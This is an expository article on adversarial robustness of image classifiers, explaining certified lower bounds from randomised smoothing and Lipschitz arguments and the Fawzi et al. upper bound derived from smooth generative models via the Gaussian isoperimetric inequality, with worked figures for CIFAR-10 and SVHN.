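# Upper and lower bounds on the adversarial robustness of image classifiers, from generative models and randomised smoothing

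## What do upper and lower bounds on robustness each say?

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its adversarial robustness is the extent to which the label stays the same when someone deliberately makes a small change to the image. Most neural networks are not very robust. Battista Biggio and colleagues found in 2013 that small, well-chosen changes to the input could make classifiers err, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same independently at about the same time. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern of noise.

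Researchers have since proved two kinds of theorem about how small the change can be. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a smooth generative model and proved an upper bound on any classifier's robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that turns an existing classifier into a new one and proves a lower bound on the new classifier's robustness, image by image. The two bounds do not apply to quite the same quantity, so the gap between them is a poor measure of the room for improvement unless that difference is accounted for.

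### The size of a change

To a computer an image is a list of *m* numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them. A perturbation δ is another list of *m* numbers, which an attacker adds to the image *x*. It is adversarial if the classifier *f* then gives a different label, so that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*). Two measures of its size matter here:

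$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_m^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a perturbation can alter every pixel and still have a small ℓ∞ norm. Cohen and colleagues point out that an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel through all 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the perturbation sizes customary on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models designed to resist attack. They are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on the much larger ImageNet collection.

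These budgets are not interchangeable. A change of 8/255 to every one of 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget for the same images. In general, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √*m* ‖δ‖∞ for a change δ to an image with *m* values. An ℓ2 lower bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore gives an ℓ∞ lower bound of only 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. For the same ℓ2 bound, the ℓ∞ bound gets smaller as the number of pixels grows.

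### The robustness radius

The robustness radius of a classifier at an image is the size of the smallest change that alters its answer:

$$r(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}.$$

This definition does not include the correct label, so a useless classifier that answers "cat" to every image has an infinite radius everywhere. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proof that the answer is constant around a misclassified image proves only that the classifier stays wrong there.

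For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius is simply the distance from the image to a flat boundary, and a formula gives it exactly. For a neural network, deciding whether any change up to a given size alters the answer is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, tried to pin the radius down to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of handwritten digits, on a small network. Their faster procedure finished 185 of the images before the time limit, and the ordinary one 160. For the networks that people use on photographs, then, the radius is a number that exists but that usually nobody can compute. Four kinds of result bound it, or seem to:

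| Result | What it covers | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | One classifier at one image | Upper bound on the robustness radius |
| Guarantee (certificate) | One classifier at one image | Lower bound on the robustness radius |
| Limit | Every classifier in a stated class, on a stated fraction of images | Upper bound on the robustness radius |
| Limit on a certification method | Every guarantee that the method can give | Upper bound on the radius it can prove; no bound on the true radius |

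### An attack at 1.2 and a guarantee to 0.7

Suppose an attack, meaning a search procedure for adversarial perturbations, finds one of ℓ2 length 1.2 for an image that a classifier labels correctly. The radius is then at most 1.2, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered image and seeing the wrong label. The radius may well be smaller, because the search problem has many local optima and attacks generally don't guarantee that the perturbation they find is the shortest.

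A lower bound needs a different sort of argument, since no one can try every perturbation. One way is to bound how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose the network computes a score for each class and picks the highest, and suppose the scores have a Lipschitz constant *L*, so that moving the image a distance *t* moves the list of scores by at most *Lt*. The label changes only when another class catches up with the leader. In the ℓ2 norm the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 *Lt*, so a lead of *M* gives

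$$r(x)\ \ge\ \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

which is the central formula in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues. With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.99 it comes to 0.7. That number is a guarantee, or certificate: no perturbation shorter than 0.7 changes the answer, whatever attack someone invents later.

The radius therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.2. If a second attack searches out to 1.0 and finds nothing, the interval stays the same, because the attack may have missed a perturbation of length 0.8. Cohen and colleagues note that a failed attack shows only that one particular search failed. Many defences that looked strong were later defeated by better attacks.

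The interval also stays the same if a certification method cannot certify 0.9. Many such methods replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger set of simpler shape. Anderson and colleagues explain that if the larger set crosses into the wrong label, the method returns no certificate, even if no real output crosses. Given enough time, an exact verifier would find either a proof, which raises the lower bound to 0.9, or a counterexample, which lowers the upper bound to 0.9. Elsaleh and colleagues repeated this step at successive radii, as in a binary search, until the bounds nearly met or time ran out.

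### From one image to a test set

Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every change up to ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that it gets right with a guarantee of at least ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that it gets right and for which a given attack found no adversarial perturbation up to ε. On any one set of images,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

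The example image counts as a success on all three measures at ε = 0.5 and as a failure on all three at ε = 1.5. At ε = 1.0, it counts toward accuracy under attack but not certified accuracy, and whether it counts toward robust accuracy is unknown.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds depends heavily on the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. On images it had not trained on, its accuracy is 79.21% without any attack and 68.39% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its certified accuracy, the share of images for which it is proven to be right under all such changes, is 65.08%. Its robust accuracy on those images is therefore known to within 3.3 percentage points. To train it they used a second network, the "teacher", which had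 been trained on adversarial examples but not to be provably robust. The teacher has a higher accuracy under attack, 72.41%, but its certified accuracy is about zero because the verifier could neither prove nor disprove robustness for any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The teacher's robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere up to 72.41%. AutoAttack's good reputation makes the upper end more plausible, but it doesn't establish a lower bound.

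Weak attacks account for some of the gap between accuracy measured under attack and the proved lower bound. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) examined networks trained to be provably robust. Fixing known faults in the attack lowered the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 model, this brought the accuracy within 0.46 points of the bound.

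These percentages are averages, which can hide images with very small radii. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones they expected to lie near a boundary, and then trained a network on adversarial examples in the usual way. For 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose wrong label the network had learned, they could restore the original label with an ℓ∞ change of at most 8/255. An ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 36.82% of the images that the network classified correctly. A high rate is unsurprising given how they chose the images, but robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, so that figure alone would not have revealed the weak spots.

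Jung and Szyller also point out that one adversarial example cannot refute a reported robust accuracy of 90%, because the figure already allows for failures, whereas a single counterexample inside a certified radius refutes the certificate. Certificates from randomised smoothing are an exception. They carry a small stated chance of error (0.1% in most of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues), so a counterexample would be very surprising but not a refutation. Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of the image it was computed for. According to *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), estimating how accurate the classifier will be on new images under attack requires the certified share of a held-out set of images.

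### When a method cannot prove more

Some negative theorems limit only a method of proving robustness and don't rule out robust classifiers. Randomised smoothing runs a base classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most frequent answer. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_{\infty}$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that for the ℓ∞ guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier, the variance of the noise on nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so the noise hides the content of large enough images.

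This does not show that every classifier is fragile to ℓ∞ changes on large images, or that no other method could prove one robust. The 65.08% that Melis and colleagues report is an ℓ∞ guarantee from a verifier that adds no noise, though it is for small images. Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee "tight", meaning that no larger radius can be proved from how often the base classifier gives each label on the noisy copies alone. A particular smoothed classifier may still be robust at a larger radius.

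### A ceiling for every classifier

A limit that applies to every classifier has to depend on the images rather than on how any particular classifier works. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the images come from a generator, a function *g* that turns a vector *z* of *d* random numbers, each from the standard normal distribution, into an image *g*(*z*). The space of these vectors is called the latent space. In practice *g* is a neural network, and a small change in *z* usually changes the image only slightly. The theorem requires a precise version of this property, a bound on how far apart two images can be when their latent vectors are close.

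We also need Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most *t*, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into a distance. Both theorems use it. The limit converts shares of images into distances in latent space, and smoothing converts shares of noisy copies into distances between images.

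The resulting limit has the form "for every classifier, at least this fraction of images has a radius of at most η". It applies to a fraction of the images, so it doesn't limit the radius of any particular one. If at least half of all images must have a radius of 5 or less, no classifier can have a median radius of 6, but a single image can still have a radius of 50. The limit also depends on how the classifier divides up the images. It constrains classifiers that put no more than half of the images in any one class, but not a classifier that always answers "cat".

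Fawzi and colleagues derive their upper bound for in-distribution robustness, where the altered image must be one that the generator can produce. The robustness radius defined above is unconstrained robustness, where the altered image can be any image. An attacker with more images to choose from never needs a larger change, so unconstrained robustness is at most in-distribution robustness, and an upper bound on in-distribution robustness holds for both.

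Suppose that a limit permits a median radius of 5 on some set of images, and that the best certified classifier has a median guarantee of 0.5. The limit would allow a classifier ten times as robust as that guarantee, but it does not show that one exists. The inequality may be loose. Fawzi and colleagues find that it becomes exact if the generator stretches distances by precisely the permitted amount and the classifier's boundary is flat in latent space, but a flat boundary there need not separate cats from trucks. The limit also covers every classifier, including functions that nobody could train or run. And the 0.5 is only a lower bound, so part of the tenfold gap may be robustness that the existing classifier already has but nobody has proved.

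A guarantee that exceeded the limit would be easier to interpret, because only the limit depends on an assumption about where images come from. If someone certified a classifier as robust to perturbations of a given size on more images than the limit allows, and both proofs were sound, then the generator could not be a correct description of those images.

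## How does a smooth generative model limit the robustness of every classifier?

Suppose that a classifier sorts vectors instead of images. Each vector *z* consists of *d* independent standard normal numbers, and the classifier answers "cat" if the first number, *z*₁, is zero or more and "truck" if it is negative. The shortest move that changes the answer has length |*z*₁|. About half of all standard normal numbers lie within 0.67 of zero, so about half of all vectors lie within 0.67 of a different answer. This holds for any *d*, even though a typical vector of 10,000 numbers has a length of about 100.

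The classifier is crude, but no other even split of the vectors between two labels leaves fewer of them close to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues extend this result to any number of labels, and then from vectors to images.

### The assumptions

The generator *g* now takes the vector *z* as input and produces the image *x* = *g*(*z*). We write ν(*A*) for the probability that *z* falls in a set *A* of latent vectors. The classifier *f* can be any function from images to *K* labels, whether a neural network, a lookup table or a person's judgement.

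The theorem does place a condition on the generator. There must be an increasing, invertible function ω, the modulus of continuity, such that for every pair of latent vectors

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\|\ \le\ \omega\big(\|z-z'\|_2\big).$$

The norm on the left can be any norm on images, while distance in latent space is always Euclidean. The simplest case is ω(*t*) = *Lt*, where *L* is the generator's Lipschitz constant. With *L* = 3, moving the latent vector by 0.5 moves the image by at most 1.5. The inverse ω⁻¹(η) is a latent distance over which the image cannot move by more than η.

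This condition is weaker than Lipschitz continuity. It allows ω(0) to be greater than zero, so the generator can jump between separate clusters of images. However, the theorem then gives no information about changes smaller than ω(0).

In this notation, the in-distribution robustness of *f* at an image *x* is

$$r_{\text{in}}(x)=\min_{z'}\ \|g(z')-x\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(g(z'))\neq f(x).$$

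### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Take a set *A* of latent vectors and let *A*_η be the set of all vectors within distance η of it, including *A* itself. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability that the enlarged set can have:

$$\text{if }\ \nu(A)=\Phi(a),\quad\text{then}\quad \nu(A_\eta)\ \ge\ \Phi(a+\eta).$$

Christer Borell proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the early 1970s, and Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved it independently, according to Latała's *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*. Among sets of a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged by η. The half-space of vectors with *z*₁ ≤ *a* has probability Φ(*a*), and enlarging it by η moves its flat edge to *a* + η. Similarly, for ordinary volume, a ball grows by less than any other shape of the same volume when you add a layer of fixed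 thickness.

If *A* has probability one half, then *a* = 0, and at least 84% of the distribution lies within distance 1 of *A* and at least 97.7% within distance 2. If *A* has probability 1%, at least half of the distribution still lies within 2.33 of it and 99% within 4.65. The inequality does not depend on the dimension *d*.

Latała gives a short derivation from a result called Ehrhard's inequality. For sets *A* and *B*, at least one of them convex, and a weight λ between 0 and 1, let λ*A* + (1 − λ)*B* be the set of all weighted averages of a point of *A* and a point of *B*. Ehrhard's inequality is

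$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\nu(\lambda A+(1-\lambda)B)\big)\ \ge\ \lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(\nu(A))+(1-\lambda)\,\Phi^{-1}(\nu(B)).$$

Replace *A* by *A*/λ and let *B* be a ball around the origin of radius *R* = η/(1 − λ). The weighted averages are then the points of *A* shifted by up to η, so the left side becomes Φ⁻¹(ν(*A*_η)). Let λ approach 1. The term with *A* tends to Φ⁻¹(ν(*A*)) = *a*. As *R* grows without bound, the probability outside the ball shrinks so fast that Φ⁻¹(ν(*B*)) is close to *R*, so the other term tends to (1 − λ)*R* = η. Hence Φ⁻¹(ν(*A*_η)) ≥ *a* + η, which is the isoperimetric inequality.

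### Proof of the limit

Let *B*ᵢ be the set of latent vectors whose images the classifier labels *i*. These sets partition the latent space, and their shapes can be arbitrarily complicated. The share of images with label *i* is *p*ᵢ = ν(*B*ᵢ).

Let *i* be a label and *t* a distance in latent space. The latent vectors with any label other than *i* have total probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. Let *a*ᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*ᵢ). By the isoperimetric inequality, the vectors within distance *t* of a vector with another label have total probability at least Φ(*a*ᵢ + *t*).

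That enlarged set consists of the vectors with another label, which have probability Φ(*a*ᵢ), and the vectors in *B*ᵢ within *t* of them. Its probability is at least Φ(*a*ᵢ + *t*), so subtracting Φ(*a*ᵢ) shows that the vectors with label *i* within *t* of a different label have probability at least Φ(*a*ᵢ + *t*) − Φ(*a*ᵢ).

**Add up the labels.** No vector has two labels, so the probabilities add.

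**Move to images.** Put *t* = ω⁻¹(η). If *z* lies within *t* of a vector *z*′ with a different label, the smoothness condition gives ‖*g*(*z*′) − *g*(*z*)‖ ≤ ω(*t*) = η. Since *g*(*z*′) is an image that the generator can produce, the in-distribution robustness at *g*(*z*) is at most η. This is Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues:

$$\mathbb P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\Phi\big(a_i+\omega^{-1}(\eta)\big)-\Phi(a_i)\Big].$$

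Without the last step, the sum is a lower bound on the fraction of latent vectors that lie within a given distance of a vector with a different label, and it does not require a smooth generator. For a latent distance of 1 and two equally common labels, the bound is 68%. It falls to 38% if the labels split 90 to 10, and to 9% if they split 99 to 1. This happens because the guarantee is weaker for vectors with the common label. In the 90–10 case, the theorem guarantees that at least 89% of the vectors with the rare label lie within distance 1 of the boundary, but only 32% of those with the common label.

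### More classes, lower limits

Suppose that the classifier uses all *K* labels equally often. Setting the sum equal to a share *q* and solving for the latent distance gives

$$t_q=\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1-q}{K}\Big)-\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1K\Big).$$

For ten classes and *q* = ½ this is Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.645 − 1.282 = 0.36. Whatever the classifier, at least half of all latent vectors are within 0.36 of a different answer. Other cases work in the same way:

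| Equally common classes | A quarter of vectors lie within | Half lie within | Nine tenths lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

More classes mean more boundaries, and a small class has few points far from its edge. But the effect is weak, as going from 10 classes to 1,000 reduces the median by slightly less than half. Fawzi and colleagues note that the direction agrees with experiments, in which robustness falls as the number of classes rises, whereas some earlier theoretical bounds showed the opposite trend.

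Equal classes are not essential. If no class has more than half of the images, the sum is never smaller than for two equal classes, because a larger share of a small class lies near its boundary. The limit is then at least 2Φ(ω⁻¹(η)) − 1. Fawzi and colleagues state a looser formula for the same situation,

$$\mathbb P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}.$$

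The formula gives 83% at a latent distance of 2, where the exact expression for two classes gives 95%, and almost 0% at 0.67, where the exact expression gives 50%. It is convenient for showing that most images have a nearby image with another label, but poor for computing medians.

There is also a formula for *K* ≥ 5 equally common classes, and here Fawzi and colleagues appear to have made a slip:

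$$\mathbb P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}\;e^{-\eta\sqrt{\log\left(K^2/(4\pi\log K)\right)}}.$$

The η in the last exponent should be ω⁻¹(η). The formula comes from a lemma that uses the same latent distance in both exponents, and the two versions agree only if ω(*t*) = *t*. The printed version can fail even in a simple case. Suppose the generator multiplies every latent vector by 10, so that *L* = 10, and the classifier cuts latent space into ten equally likely parallel slices. For η = 10, which is a latent distance of 1, the printed formula implies that all but about one image in 90,000 lie within η of another label. But each outermost slice starts 1.28 from the centre, so the vectors beyond 2.28 on either side, 2.3% of the total, are more than 1 from any other slice. With ω⁻¹(η) in both exponents, the formula correctly gives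 at least 75%. The general sum, which the error does not affect, gives 89%.

### What does the dimension do?

The distances in the table do not depend on the latent dimension *d*. The dimension matters only for judging whether a distance such as 0.36 is small, because the average length of a latent vector lies between √(*d* − 1) and √*d*. For ten classes and *d* = 100, a quarter of vectors lie within 0.158 of a vector with a different label. That is 0.016 of the typical length, the figure that Fawzi and colleagues report for latent space in their experiments. For *d* = 10,000, the same distance would be 0.0016 of the typical length because the vectors are longer.

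If the generator has Lipschitz constant *L*, a quarter of images are within 0.158*L* of an image with another label. To judge whether that distance is small, we can divide it by the average norm of an image. Fawzi and colleagues first rescale the images so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, about √*d*, which makes the ratio about 0.158*L*/√*d*. They conclude that if *d* is large and *L* is much smaller than √*d*, small adversarial perturbations exist for every classifier.

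The condition on *L* is at least as important as the one on *d*. If a generator with 100 latent numbers is given another 9,900 that it ignores, the images and the robustness of every classifier stay the same. The latent vectors become ten times as long, so the rescaling makes the images ten times as large, and *L* grows tenfold with them, leaving the ratio *L*/√*d* unchanged. A large latent space therefore does not by itself show that robustness is low. A conference reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues raised this difficulty, asking why the norm of an image should grow with the latent dimension and pointing out that *L* also grows when images are enlarged by upsampling.

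The argument works, for example, when *g*(*z*) = *z*. Here *L* = 1 and the typical norm is √*d*, because each latent number contributes its own part of the image. A move of length 0.36 is tiny compared with that norm. More generally, the limit is small relative to the images if their variation is spread over many latent directions and no short latent move changes the image much.

At the other extreme, the limit excludes nothing in a small example that Fawzi and colleagues use to illustrate their definitions. The generator *g*(*z*) = (cos 2π*z*, sin 2π*z*) takes a single latent number and wraps the line around a circle of radius 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 2π, so for two equal classes the limit on the median is 0.67 × 2π ≈ 4.2. Every classifier satisfies this limit, because no two points on the circle are more than 2 apart.

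Because *f* can be any function, the theorem also covers human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if no small change to an image alters how people judge it, then a generator that is smooth and high-dimensional in this sense cannot correctly describe natural images.

### When is the limit exact?

Two steps in the proof can make the limit looser than necessary, the isoperimetric inequality and the smoothness condition. Suppose first that the smoothness condition is an equality, so that latent points a distance *t* apart always produce images exactly ω(*t*) apart. This is true of a generator that multiplies every latent vector by a constant, but not of a neural network that produces photographs. If two classes meet at the flat boundary *z*₁ = 0, an image has robustness at most η exactly when |*z*₁| ≤ ω⁻¹(η). This has probability 2Φ(ω⁻¹(η)) − 1, which equals the sum in Theorem 1. Therefore,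 no better limit can hold for all smooth generators when there are two equally common classes.

A decision boundary that is flat in latent space can be very curved in image space, because the generator is nonlinear. The result therefore does not favour linear classifiers on pixels.

Only half-spaces attain equality in the isoperimetric inequality. Barchiesi and Julin (2016), in *Robustness of the Gaussian concentration inequality and the Brunn-Minkowski inequality*, proved that a set that nearly attains equality must be close to a half-space, with an estimate that does not depend on the dimension. A two-class classifier can therefore approach the latent limit only if its decision boundary in latent space is almost flat. The estimate is useful only qualitatively, because its constant is about four millionths, before an exponential factor that reduces it further.

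Fawzi and colleagues remark that, more generally, the limit is exact whenever the classes are linearly separable in latent space. This cannot hold for three or more classes. The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality once per class, and the limit is exact only if every application is an equality, which requires every class to be a half-space. Two half-spaces that don't overlap have parallel boundaries, so a third class would have to fit in the slab between them and could not be a half-space.

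Finding the best arrangement is harder with several classes. *Multi-Bubble Isoperimetric Problems* (Milman, 2025) relates this problem to that of soap bubbles, which enclose fixed volumes of air with as little surface as possible. *The Gaussian Double-Bubble and Multi-Bubble Conjectures* (Milman and Neeman, 2018) solved the Gaussian version. If there are at most *d* + 1 classes, the total boundary is smallest for a simplicial cluster. For *K* equally common classes, this cluster is made by choosing *K* points at equal distances from each other, centred on the origin, and giving each latent vector the label of the nearest point. With three classes, the boundaries are three flat sheets that meet at 120° in a Y shape.

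When the distance *t* is very small, the size of that boundary determines the share of vectors within *t* of another class. For three equal classes, this share is about 1.20*t* for the simplicial cluster, compared with 1.09*t* from the sum in Theorem 1. For ten classes, the figures are 2.18*t* and 1.75*t*. So even the best ten-class classifier has about 24% more vectors very near a boundary than the theorem's minimum, which makes the theorem's limit on robustness too generous by that amount. The multi-bubble theorem covers only the size of the boundary, so it does not determine the correction at a fixed distance such as 0.36.

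Trained generators seem to arrange their classes in roughly this way. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A continuous generator that covers several separate classes must also produce some images that belong to none of them. These come from latent vectors near the boundaries between classes, so a smaller boundary means fewer bad images. On three classes of handwritten digits with a three-dimensional latent space, the regions that a separate classifier recognised looked much like the optimal Y. GANs that performed better also tended to be closer to a simplicial cluster. In such a latent space the isoperimetric step of the proof is nearly tight, so a large gap is more likely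 to come from the smoothness condition.

### The checkerboard

Whether a boundary is flat matters a great deal in high dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues compare the half-space with a checkerboard, which divides latent space into unit cubes and gives neighbouring cubes opposite labels. The label of *z* depends on whether the sum of its coordinates, each rounded down to a whole number, is even or odd. Each label gets exactly half of the vectors, as with the half-space.

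A vector is close to a different label if even one of its *d* coordinates is close to a whole number. To be farther than η from the other label, a vector must have every coordinate at least η away from the nearest whole number. For η up to ½, each coordinate satisfies this with probability at most 1 − η, whichever unit interval it falls in, and the coordinates are independent. The share of vectors within η of a different label is therefore at least

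$$1-(1-\eta)^d.$$

For *d* = 100 this reaches one half at η = 0.0069. The median distance to the half-space's flat boundary is 0.67, nearly a hundred times larger, and only about 0.6% of latent vectors lie within 0.0069 of it. As *d* grows, the checkerboard's median shrinks towards zero while the half-space's stays the same. The upper limit on latent robustness doesn't depend on the dimension, but the robustness of a particular classifier can depend on it heavily.

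Fawzi and colleagues therefore advise avoiding classifiers whose classes break up into many disconnected regions of latent space. This advice is sensible but limited, because the classifier also has to be accurate, and the shape of the true classes may leave little choice about where to put the boundary.

### Changes that leave the generator's range

The limit also holds for unconstrained robustness, *r*_unc. Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues rules out tightening it by more than a factor of two there, even though the attacker has many more images available.

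We can convert any classifier *f* into a new classifier *F* that finds the nearest image the generator can produce to its input and returns the label *f* gives that image. *F* and *f* agree on generated images, so they have the same accuracy on those images and the same in-distribution robustness.

Now let *x* be a generated image and *x*′ any image at all for which *F* gives a different label. Let *y* be the generated image nearest to *x*′. Since *x* is also a generated image, *y* is at least as close to *x*′ as *x* is. The triangle inequality then gives

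$$\|x-y\|\ \le\ \|x-x'\|+\|x'-y\|\ \le\ 2\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The label of *y* under *f* is the label of *x*′ under *F*, which differs from the label of *x*. So *y* is a generated image with a different label, and its distance from *x* is at least *r*_in(*x*). Hence ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≥ ½*r*_in(*x*) for every such *x*′, and

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\, r_{\text{in}}(x).$$

If the nearest generated image with another label is 3 away, no pixel change smaller than 1.5 alters the answer of *F*. The construction can also be used as a defence, and Fawzi and colleagues cite a similar existing method, Defense-GAN. However, the proof relies on finding the nearest generated image. In practice, this means searching the latent space, and if the search stops at a more distant image, the factor of one half is no longer guaranteed.

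### One change for two classifiers

Adversarial perturbations that someone finds for one network often work on another. Theorem 3 of Fawzi and colleagues offers a partial explanation. Let *f* and *h* be two classifiers that disagree on a share of at most δ of the generated images, and suppose that no class of *f* has a share above ½ − δ. Then the share of images for which a single perturbation of size at most η changes both answers is at least

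$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}-2\delta.$$

The proof differs from that of Theorem 1 mainly in the set it enlarges, which for each label *i* consists of the latent vectors to which neither classifier gives that label. This set has probability at least one half, by the assumption about class sizes, so most other vectors lie near it. If both classifiers give *z* the label *i*, a single move from *z* into the set changes both labels. The total must exclude the vectors on which the classifiers already disagree, which lowers it by up to 2δ because each of them counts under two labels.

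Two classifiers *f* and *h* that are each wrong on at most 2.5% of images disagree on at most 5%. At a latent distance of 2, at least 83% − 10% = 73% of images then have a perturbation that changes both classifiers' answers. The two new answers may differ. The theorem also doesn't show that a perturbation chosen by attacking *f* alone will change the answer of *h*, which is what experiments on transfer usually test.

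### Changed answers and wrong answers

None of these results depends on the correct label. Theorem 1 does not limit the robustness of a constant classifier, such as one that always answers "cat", because every term of the sum is zero.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three definitions of a successful attack that other papers tend to treat as one. The classifier's answer for the altered image can differ from its answer for the original image, from the correct label of the original, or from the correct label of the altered image. Only the third definition guarantees an error on the altered image. They place the work of Fawzi and colleagues under the first. The three definitions coincide if the classifier is right about the original images and the correct label never changes within the distance considered.

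That second condition is natural for imperceptible changes to a photograph, but it fails at the distances where Theorem 1 gives a meaningful bound. The correct labelling is itself a function from images to labels, so the theorem applies to it. If the generator produces ten equally common true classes, and every generated image has a correct label, then at least half of the images lie within ω(0.36) of an image whose correct label is different, and a perfect classifier must label the two differently. The limit partly concerns images that lie between classes, and its relevance to photographs depends on how many such images there are.

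Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) note in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the proofs by Fawzi and colleagues can also be adapted to limit the distance to an error. The adapted proof enlarges the set of latent vectors that the classifier gets wrong, instead of the set assigned to other classes. If the classifier's error rate is Φ(*a*), then at least Φ(*a* + ω⁻¹(η)) of images lie within η of an error. At an error rate of 1%, at least half of all latent vectors are within 2.33 of an error. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this distance by only 0.76, to 3.09.

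Diochnos and colleagues found almost the same numbers without a generator, for inputs that are random strings of *n* bits and an attacker who flips some of them. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, about 1.17√*n* flips are enough to turn half of all strings into ones it gets wrong. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips.

This version of the limit applies even to the constant classifier, which is already wrong on 90% of images when there are ten equally common true classes. A classifier that makes no mistakes is exempt because there is no set of errors to enlarge, though Theorem 1 still limits how far its images can be from ones it classifies differently.

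## What limits did the method give for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and how firm are they?

Theorem 1 gives a number for real data only if we have a generator and know its modulus of continuity ω. Fawzi and colleagues trained one generator on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs in which the task is to name the central digit. Both are DCGANs, an early type of convolutional GAN, with *d* = 100 latent numbers.

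They then attacked six classifiers, three for each dataset, on images from the generators. These images needed no labels, because the robustness radius depends only on whether the classifier's answer changes. The attack, DeepFool, repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. As with any attack, the measured values are upper bounds on the true radii.

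### Estimating ω

The exact ω(*t*) is the largest image change over all pairs of latent vectors up to *t* apart, so a single unusually sensitive spot in latent space can determine it. Fawzi and colleagues used a version, ω_κ(*t*), that permits exceptions. Let *s*ₜ(*z*) be the largest image change that a move of length up to *t* from the latent vector *z* can produce. Then ω_κ(*t*) is the smallest value that *s*ₜ(*z*) has a probability of at most κ of reaching or exceeding.

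Let *p*(*t*) be the share of latent vectors that must lie within *t* of a different label, according to the version of Theorem 1 that leaves out the generator's smoothness. At most a share κ of all latent vectors are exceptions, so

$$\mathbb P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\omega_\kappa(t)\big)\ \ge\ p(t)-\kappa.$$

For a limit at the 25th percentile, κ is therefore *p*(*t*) − 0.25. With ten equally common classes, *p*(0.158) is exactly 25%, so κ is 0 and we can't ignore any latent vectors. At *t* = 0.36, *p*(*t*) is 50%, so we can ignore the most sensitive quarter and use the 75th percentile of *s*ₜ. At *t* = 1.04 we can ignore the most sensitive 65%, but the latent moves are much longer. Every *t* gives a valid limit, and the lowest limit is the most informative.

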